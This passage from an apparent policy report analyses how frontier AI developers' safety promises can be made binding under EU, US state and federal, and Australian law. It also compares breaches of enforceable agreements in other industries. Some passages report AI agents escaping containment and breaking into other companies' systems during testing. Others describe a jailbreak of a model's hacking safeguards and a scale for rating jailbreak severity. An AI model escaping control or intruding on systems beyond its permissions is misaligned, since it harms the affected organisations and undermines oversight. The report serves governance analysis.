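Signatories' claims also need checking. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same criticism would apply to commitments under Article 93, whose value depends on how well the Commission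 can detect a breach.

### California: a company's own words become its duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write and publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally.

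The company must then follow its framework, and the state Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty if it does not. The legislature let companies decide most of what their frameworks say but made the frameworks enforceable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as trusting developers to design their own risk management while empowering government to check their claims. SB 53 thus gives legal force to what was previously a pledge, without any negotiation.

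The drawback is that a precise promise now carries more legal risk than a vague one. For example, two developers might have equally dangerous models. The first has written that it will not release such a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. The second has written that it will apply "safeguards we consider proportionate". If both release after one day of testing, the first has plainly broken the law and the second probably has not, so a careful lawyer would advise the first to make its framework less specific.

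The Google DeepMind revision that Zhu found illustrates this difference. A prosecutor could use evidence to check whether a company had correctly applied a threshold of twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI research, but would struggle to prove that it had misapplied one based on "historical rates". There is no evidence that Google DeepMind made the change because of SB 53, but the change would reduce its legal risk under that law.

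SB 53 limits how vague a framework can be. The framework must cover every subject on the statutory list, and the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. The state could also interpret the list strictly. Singer and colleagues describe California as choosing, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be at the start of implementation. Requiring a lot of detail would remove much of the advantage of writing less.

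But a developer can still change its framework without anyone's consent. After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should make silent revisions like those Zhu counted less common. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect and explained its reasons at length, which is all the law requires of a company that weakens a promise. SB 53 therefore fails the test on changing terms but passes the other three: a public body can enforce the promise, the statute fixes the sanction, and a court settles disputes.

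A negotiated agreement could fill that gap. If the Attorney General sued a developer for departing from its framework, the two sides could settle by agreeing to a court judgment that barred the developer from changing the relevant passages for several years. No penalty or settlement under SB 53 was publicly known by 4 December 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, and it places duties only on developers, not on the companies that supply their computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the two laws set different reporting deadlines (New York's is 72 hours) and that RAISE, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers.

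Illinois' SB 315 also requires developers to undergo third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York considered such a requirement but removed it, and the final laws only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. The Illinois rule could help when a developer's framework is vague, because an outside evaluator may find dangers that the developer never promised to look for.

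All three laws face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. Congress has not passed one, and Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Uuk. If Congress did override the state laws, a developer's framework could go back to being only a pledge. This is a reason to repeat the important promises in an agreement that does not depend on a state statute.

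### Federal deception law

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Act already covers AI developers, so the FTC can act against a developer whose public statement turns out to be false, even if the developer has signed no agreement.

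This law is easier to apply to some safety promises than others. Business customers run AI agents on their own systems, so they would care about a false claim that the agents stay within their permissions. It would be harder to show that people choose a chatbot because its developer tests whether it helps with biological weapons. Promises about the future are also difficult, because a company that sincerely meant to hire an auditor and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone. A statement that opens with "we believe" is even harder to prove false.

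The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It relies mainly on settlements, in which the company agrees to a proposed order, the public has 30 days to comment, and the commissioners then make the order final, usually for 20 years. A company that violates the order can owe a penalty for each violation. An order can require far more than the original promise. In data-security cases, the FTC has often required companies to pay for regular outside assessments. A similar order for a frontier developer could require evaluations, reports and repairs, which would make it a fairly complete safety agreement.

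A developer can't undo such an order on its own, but the order may not survive a change of government. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for removing burdensome rules. A developer under an order could lobby to have it set aside too.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The inquiry had produced no public order by 4 December. Two months would be very fast for an FTC investigation, so the lack of an order is weak evidence of how the inquiry will end.

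### Contracts with a federal agency

A federal agency can also sign a contract with a developer without waiting for anyone to break a law, but only for purposes that Congress has given the agency. CAISI, for example, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no general power to regulate companies. Federal law allows government laboratories to sign cooperative research agreements, under which a company may contribute money, services or equipment and the laboratory may contribute anything except money. These agreements are a sound basis for joint testing but a weaker one for punishing a developer that releases a model too early, because such punishment has little to do with research.

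Officials must generally pass money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise, so a daily penalty like the one in clause 3 of the model agreement would not fund more testing. That may be for the best, since an agency that kept the money would have a reason to find breaches.

An agency has more power when it is the customer. It can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts safety terms, and can cancel the contract if the developer breaks them. This works only while the developer wants the government's business, and the terms would ordinarily cover what the government buys, not every model the company builds.

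After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, according to CSIS. But the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme for early access, and CAISI still cannot require any developer to hand over a model.

### Enforceable undertakings in Australia

In Australia, section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 allows the competition and consumer regulator to accept a written undertaking from a company on any matter within the regulator's powers. The company can withdraw or change the undertaking only with the regulator's consent. If the regulator believes the company has broken a term, it can go to the Federal Court, which may order the company to comply, to compensate people who lost money, and to pay the government up to the amount the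 company gained from the breach. Other Australian regulators, including the privacy regulator, have similar powers.

The regulator has to prove only that the company broke the undertaking. It does not have to return to the original complaint, as the European Commission probably must under the AI Act. But a payment tied to the company's gain may deter very little. A developer that skips a promised evaluation saves perhaps a few weeks and the cost of the test, and a court may find it hard to estimate the commercial value of those weeks.

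Australian regulators have a reason to use this power, because Punto Informatico lists Australian sites among the escaped agents' targets. As of 4 December 2026, no undertaking from OpenAI on the safety of its models, or request for one, was publicly known. Regulators often negotiate undertakings in private, so talks may have taken place. A regulator that wanted an undertaking would have to show that the incident falls within its remit, for instance because the agents had taken personal data or OpenAI had misled its Australian customers.

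## What did Anthropic promise the US government in June 2026?

Anthropic's promises to the US government are the nearest thing to a binding safety agreement with a frontier developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to restrict two Anthropic models three days after their release. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had repaired a safeguard and made several promises, and warned that the controls could return if Anthropic broke its promises.

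### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary to raise concerns about both models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

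The two sides give different accounts of the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalled that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic recalled a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

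Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

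Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore act within a day.

### Was the order justified?

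Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei had declined the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

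Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

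About 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI, told The Irish Times that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and that this is widely agreed (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If so, requiring models to have no jailbreaks would mean withdrawing all of them.

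The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report. It added that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but the government has not published one.

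Still, officials could not have known on 12 June how broad the bypass was. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a broad one would have given the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities. That could justify stopping access for a few days while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline until the end of the month.

### How the models came back

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had resolved their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in an article republished by Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly because it had filed to go public only weeks before.

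On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He recorded that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks suspect requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

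### The promises

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises from Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The promises also appear in Anthropic's announcement of the same day, which is longer and more specific.

| Promise | Where it appears | Measure or date |
|---|---|---|
| Find and address security risks | Letter | None |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Letter | None |
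| Inform the government of malicious activity | Letter | None |
| Notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Announcement | "Quickly" |
| Share new safeguards so that others can test them | Announcement | None |
| Give the government early copies of threat reports | Announcement | Before publication |
| Join the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Announcement | No date, but easy to check |
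| Give early access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Announcement | Before broad release, with no number of days |
| Provide computing power for government testing and research | Announcement | "Significant", with no amount |
| Set up teams to work on shared government priorities | Announcement | No size or date |
| Work towards a voluntary industry standard | Announcement | None |

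None of these promises includes a calendar date or an amount. Anthropic could keep its promise of early access by handing over a model the day before launch, which is the same weakness as in "We will test before release". Anthropic could have specified a period, since the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June executive order allows for access up to 30 days before release. The promise also covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not specify who decides which models qualify.

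Anthropic described the promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, without saying which were which. It had already worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A general promise of early access would therefore probably not have prevented the June dispute, but an agreed procedure for handling flaws found after release might have.

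Anthropic has proposed part of such a procedure. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. How far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many different harmful tasks it works for.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily others can find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic also wrote that it would begin preliminary countermeasures "immediately" after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. This is the closest it came to a remediation deadline, but it appears in the proposal for industry, not in the list of commitments to the government, and it applies only after someone has confirmed how severe the jailbreak is.

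It is also unclear which commitments are conditions of the deal. Lutnick referred to Anthropic's "commitments", which could mean the three he listed, the longer public list, or something the two sides have not published. Spencer Fane concludes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. If Anthropic halved its computing allocation next year, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken a condition of the deal.

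### The threat to bring the controls back

In the last paragraph of the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Because a change in circumstances is enough, Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose access to its foreign customers if Commerce decided that the world had become more dangerous.

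The Commerce Department can enforce a promise through an export control without going to court or proving that it has lost money, and the sanction would hurt a developer more than most fines. Few developers would skip a promised evaluation if they expected to lose their best product immediately.

Export controls are poorly suited to enforcing some of the promises. One rule that Lutnick cited applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Failing to report a jailbreak might increase that risk, but failing to supply computing power for joint research would not, so Commerce might have no lawful way to punish the second failure with an export control.

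Commerce's authority was uncertain even in June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. Anthropic's customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy. The export-control bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, but the withdrawal may have left the court with little to decide.

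The sanction can also be out of proportion to the breach. The June order cut off hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, whom it did not mention, over what may have been a minor flaw. Threatening to do this again over a late report would not be very believable. With the partial release on 26 June, Commerce showed that it could adjust access organisation by organisation, which suggests a better approach. An agreement could set out such steps in advance, for instance by restricting only new customers after a first breach.

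A future order might also be much weaker than the first. The restriction on foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. If Anthropic builds a reliable nationality check, the same order would leave American users with full access, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

Anthropic has particular reason to want written criteria because it has been fighting another part of the US government in court. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had violated the company's First and Fifth Amendment rights when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress. An appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. Neither case concerned export controls, but after these disputes Anthropic cannot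 easily assume that officials will use an open-ended power only for safety.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, with both models still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Sam Liccardo's office.

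In August, five Democratic senators sent a longer letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns and that it cannot be passive about dangerous models. They asked nine questions, which nearly list what the June deal lacks, and requested answers within 30 days. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what notice a company would get, how it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and how the company could appeal.

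The senators also asked what legal basis officials have for requesting changes to a model while threatening export controls, and how the government records those requests. This matters because Anthropic trained its new classifier under those conditions. If officials make such requests by telephone and keep no record, nobody can later check whether a company complied or whether the request was sensible.

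In July, Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, S&P Global reported. For now, he pointed to the June executive order, which is voluntary. When a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat in Lutnick's letter may therefore influence developers that never made the promises.

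### How the deal does on the four tests

The deal is stronger than the White House accord but falls well short of a binding agreement. It partly meets the test of enforcement by a public body. Commerce can punish a breach if its legal theory holds, but no known term would let a court order Anthropic to keep a promise. The deal also partly meets the test of stating the sanction in advance, since Anthropic knows what Commerce may do but not which breaches would lead to it or how long the controls would last.

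The deal probably fails the test on changing terms. Anthropic cannot rewrite Lutnick's letter, but nearly all the detail is in its own announcement, which it can replace at any time. Commerce has even more freedom, since it can reconsider the whole arrangement if circumstances change. The deal clearly fails the last test, because no neutral body can settle disputes. A court might review a new order, but it would decide whether Commerce had acted lawfully, not whether Anthropic had kept its word.

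### Since the deal

As far as is publicly known, Commerce had not reimposed the controls or accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment by 4 December 2026. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has complied, because neither side has to publish anything about compliance.

The escaped agents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer show how hard it would be to judge compliance. Anthropic had promised to tell the government about malicious activity. That phrase plainly covers criminals who misuse Claude, but it may not cover a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test, when no person intended any harm. A definition of one or two sentences would have settled whether such cases count.

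In November, Commerce removed its only standing control on model weights through a new rule on advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was part of a Biden-era rule that Commerce had already decided not to enforce. Commerce would therefore probably need another individual letter to restrict Anthropic's models again. The new chip rule also restricts remote access to computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A new order against Anthropic would invite a similar challenge to the bureau's authority.

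## What happened when companies broke such agreements in other industries?

No regulator has yet had to prove that a frontier developer broke a binding safety promise. Regulators in other industries have enforced similar promises for years, and their records show how breaches are discovered, how long sanctions take and what they achieve. American health care has the closest equivalent to a complete safety agreement.

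### A corporate integrity agreement, part by part

When a drug company or hospital settles a fraud case with the US government, the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG) often asks it to sign a corporate integrity agreement too. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the company accepts a list of duties, and in return the inspector general agrees not to seek its exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. These programmes pay nothing for what an excluded company supplies, so exclusion would ruin many hospitals.

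Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, which sells a drug for kidney transplant patients, admitted paying kickbacks to hospital staff and specialty pharmacies and agreed to pay more than $46 million. It then signed a five-year agreement with HHS-OIG in August 2026. The *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) has most of the parts that an AI safety agreement would need.

Veloxis has 90 days to hire an independent organisation to review its systems and transactions. Veloxis chooses the reviewer but must disclose all past and current work between them. HHS-OIG can reject the choice within 30 days, or order a replacement later if it doubts the reviewer's independence or competence. The reviewer has access to any records and staff it needs. HHS-OIG can also ask for drafts and letters exchanged between the reviewer and Veloxis, which makes it harder for the company to privately persuade the reviewer to soften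 a finding.

Veloxis must report, among other things, anything that "a reasonable person would consider a probable violation" of certain laws, so it cannot wait for proof. The report must identify the root cause and explain what the company has done about it. Veloxis has 30 days to report, but that period starts only when it determines that a reportable event exists, so a slow internal investigation could delay a report by months.

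Veloxis's agreement with HHS-OIG sets stipulated penalties of up to $2,500 a day for breaking most sections and up to $50,000 for each false statement or certification. To collect, HHS-OIG first sends a demand letter stating the violation and the amount owed. Veloxis then has 20 days to pay or request a hearing.

**Hearing.** An administrative judge in the health department hears the dispute, and either side can appeal to the department's appeals board. In a penalty case, the judge decides only whether Veloxis complied and, if not, for how long. Veloxis has to prove that it complied fully and on time, which reverses the usual burden of proof. It has also agreed not to take the dispute to an ordinary court afterwards. This process is quick and cheap for the government, but the judge and the board belong to the same department as the inspector general, so they are less neutral than the expert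 panel in clause 5 of the model agreement.

The agreement has no express cure period, meaning a set time to fix a breach. Veloxis can request an extension before a deadline passes, and it has 20 days to respond to a notice of material breach before HHS-OIG decides whether to exclude it. Some older agreements were more generous. One gave the company ten days after a demand letter to fix the problem, according to a judge's decision published by the HHS Departmental Appeals Board.

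Each material breach can lead to exclusion from the federal programmes for up to five years. Material breaches include failing to report a reportable event, making a false statement, and again breaking a requirement that has already led to a demand letter. A small daily penalty can therefore be the first step towards exclusion.

### How health companies broke their agreements

Friendship Home Healthcare had promised to repay any overpayment from federal health programmes within 30 days of its outside reviewer finding one. The reviewer's audits found overpayments, which Friendship repaid late. The Departmental Appeals Board of the US Department of Health and Human Services ruled that the department's inspector general could charge a daily penalty of $2,500 separately for each late repayment. It upheld $1,322,500 in stipulated penalties, equal to 529 days at that rate.

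*Grace and Theophilus Egbujor Excluded for Material Breach*, a 2021 HHS-OIG notice, records that after the penalties, two people, apparently Friendship's owners, were excluded for five years because they had failed to obey a decision of the appeals board. HHS-OIG had warned them five months earlier. Friendship's breach was about as easy to prove as a breach can be, since the reviewer had already calculated the sums and the only question left was when the company had paid.

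In a more recent and slower case, Oglethorpe, which ran psychiatric hospitals, signed an agreement in January 2021 after a $10.25 million settlement over alleged kickbacks to patients and unnecessary admissions. According to the Justice Department's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M*, Oglethorpe's own consultants then found that Medicare had overpaid the company, which allegedly kept the money. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) treats keeping the overpayments as the breach of the agreement. The government's published documents do not identify which promise Oglethorpe broke.

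A nurse, Whitney Treloar, sued Oglethorpe on the government's behalf in May 2022, and three other former employees, including the chief fiscal officer, later joined her. US law gives such whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* dates the exclusion agreement to July 2025, more than three years after the lawsuit began. The company and three executives accepted a ten-year exclusion that would not start until July 2026. They also agreed to pay $32 million for the overpayments, without admitting liability.

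HHS-OIG has also punished companies for hiding problems. In 2014 it excluded CSHM, which ran children's dental clinics, after the company failed to report concerns about the quality of care, did not keep required logs and submitted false certifications, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

Most known penalties are much smaller. In 2025 HHS-OIG listed stipulated penalties of $1,600, $7,500 and $74,000. Its separate list of penalties and material breaches has no entry between September 2021 and April 2025, although Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review 2025* counts 71 new agreements from 2022 to 2024. Nearly every company may have complied, or HHS-OIG may have missed breaches or dealt with them informally. Outsiders cannot tell which, so it is hard to judge how well these agreements work.

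### T-Mobile and the late reports

T-Mobile signed a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 because its merger with Sprint would leave the combined company with a foreign owner. It promised to protect certain sensitive data and to report unauthorised access. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent such access and did not report some incidents promptly. The late reporting delayed the committee's investigation, and CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

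CFIUS has not explained how it discovered the breach. It sent a first notice of penalty in 2023 and settled on $60 million in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. T-Mobile blamed technical problems that affected a few law enforcement requests for information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). The company also maintained that it had reported the matter in time. A deadline set in hours from a defined event would have left less room for disagreement about whether it had.

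The penalty was the largest in CFIUS's history but equalled only about seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. Publicity may have mattered more. CFIUS had previously kept secret the names of companies it fined, and a US official quoted in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) argued that being open about enforcement encourages other companies to comply.

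### Microsoft and the missing browser screen

Microsoft committed to showing Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of web browsers, and in December 2009 the European Commission made that commitment legally binding for five years. This ended a case about Microsoft bundling its own browser with Windows. In 2011 Microsoft released Windows 7 Service Pack 1 without the screen, and about 15 million users did not see the screen between May 2011 and July 2012.

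Microsoft called the omission a technical error and said it had believed it was complying when it filed its December 2011 compliance report. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's reports, and it opened an investigation in July 2012 after outsiders alerted it. Its staff could have found the problem themselves by checking a new computer. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1% of the company's annual revenue and well below the legal maximum of 10%.

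This was the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking a competition commitment. It had to show only that Microsoft had broken its commitment, not that bundling the browser was illegal. Commitments under the EU AI Act seem to lack this advantage. An AI developer could plausibly breach an agreement in the same way, by complying when it signs and then ceasing to comply after a routine update, without anyone deciding to break the promise.

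### Facebook's two orders

In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. The order also required the company to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. The FTC later alleged that Facebook began to break the order within months. Users who limited their posts to friends were still sharing data with the developers of apps those friends used.

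The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, did not stop this. In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC was largely testing controls that Facebook had chosen and described. The FTC announced its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers had reported the data transfer.

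Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue, to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier order. A new order required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee of its board, have Mark Zuckerberg regularly certify its compliance, and notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that an incident had compromised the data of 500 or more users. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did too little to change how Facebook made money. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, which Meta disputed.

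A large penalty therefore did not end the dispute. But the second order had much better terms than the first, because the FTC required named people, dates and a numerical trigger for reports instead of just a general duty to have a programme.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. In January 2021 the department agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and to drop the charge if Boeing met the agreement's terms. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest went to airlines. It also promised to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing, rather than an independent monitor, would report on that programme.

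On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the promised programme. Boeing disagreed. This dispute was much harder to settle than the question of whether Friendship had paid on time, because it concerned the programme across the whole company.

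Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but the judge rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the parties planned to choose the monitor. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a conviction. Under a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance, and hire a consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that the agreement served the public interest.

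Boeing paid heavily but avoided the conviction it had risked under the first agreement. The government had reason to hesitate because Boeing is a major defence supplier and a conviction could have put its contracts at risk. The government could be similarly cautious with a frontier developer whose models it depends on.

### Less famous agreements

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often agreements fail. The complete list of penalties that CFIUS has published since 2018 is more representative. Seven of its nine entries are for breaking a security agreement or a letter of assurance (a similar written promise). One company paid $100,000 and another paid $200,000 for missing deadlines to sell a foreign owner's stake.

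An $8.5 million penalty imposed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is more relevant to AI. The penalized company's agreement gave oversight duties to a security director and a board committee. Its majority shareholders arranged the removal of every independent director, which left the security director's post vacant and the committee defunct. CFIUS treated this as a breach in itself, without having to prove that any secret had leaked.

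The list understates the number of breaches because CFIUS often sends a letter recording a violation instead of imposing a fine. It does this mostly for first, accidental and limited violations that did not harm national security, but it has also done so when a company failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. The letter can count against the company if it commits another violation, which seems a sensible way to treat small mistakes.

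CFIUS also enforced very little for most of its history. According to officials quoted in Insurance Journal, it issued six penalties in the 18 months before August 2024, three times as many as it had issued from 1975 to 2022. In April 2024, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented process for making timely enforcement decisions. The committee was by then monitoring more than 200 agreements, and the GAO recommended that it plan better for the staff it would need as that number grew. An AI agency could have the same problem if it signs agreements faster than it hires people to check them.

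Environmental policy offers the best evidence on whether negotiated promises change behaviour. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed voluntary and negotiated agreements. It found that companies had met most of the targets, but that in only a few cases had the environment improved much more than it would have anyway. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer reached a similar conclusion in *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. The typical improvement in those cases was around 5%.

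Many of those agreements had no real sanction, so they may be better evidence about pledges than about binding agreements. But a sanction does not solve the problem of easy targets. Britain's Climate Change Agreements gave energy-intensive companies an 80% discount on an energy tax, which they could lose if they missed negotiated targets. Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner (2014) found that factories paying the full tax cut their energy intensity more than factories in the scheme. The government would probably have saved more energy by charging everyone the full tax.

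A regulator negotiating with a frontier developer faces the same risk, because the developer knows better than the regulator which evaluations its next model will pass and would naturally prefer to promise to pass those. Perfect compliance could then mean that the agreement required very little.

### What carries over to AI

Companies in these cases rarely volunteered their breaches to regulators. Employees, newspapers and outsiders exposed many of them, and two companies under outside or official supervision filed reassuring reports while they were in breach. An AI agreement should therefore give the evaluator direct access to systems and logs, and protect employees who contact the regulator. It could also copy the Veloxis agreement's rule on the reviewer's draft reports.

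Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest health agreements, describes another term worth copying. A company must disclose whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or its reports to HHS-OIG, and must check the accuracy of anything the AI helped to write. AI developers already use their own models for much of their work, so they might well use a model to draft a report on that model's failures.

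The CFIUS case about missing directors applies almost directly to the internal teams and board committees in the White House accord. An agreement could make it a breach to leave a post on one of these bodies vacant for more than, say, 30 days. It could also bind anyone who buys the business, as the Veloxis agreement does, so a developer could not escape its duties by selling a model to another company.

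The speed of these sanctions would be a serious problem for AI.

| Company | First known breach | What drew attention to it | Outcome | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oglethorpe | 2021 or 2022 | Probably a lawsuit by former employees | Ten-year exclusion, agreed July 2025 | Three to four years |
| T-Mobile | August 2020 | Not public | $60 million penalty, 2024 | Over three years |
| Microsoft | May 2011 | Outside reports to the Commission | €561 million fine, March 2013 | 22 months |
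| Facebook | Late 2012 | Newspaper reports in 2018 | $5 billion settlement, July 2019 | Over six years |
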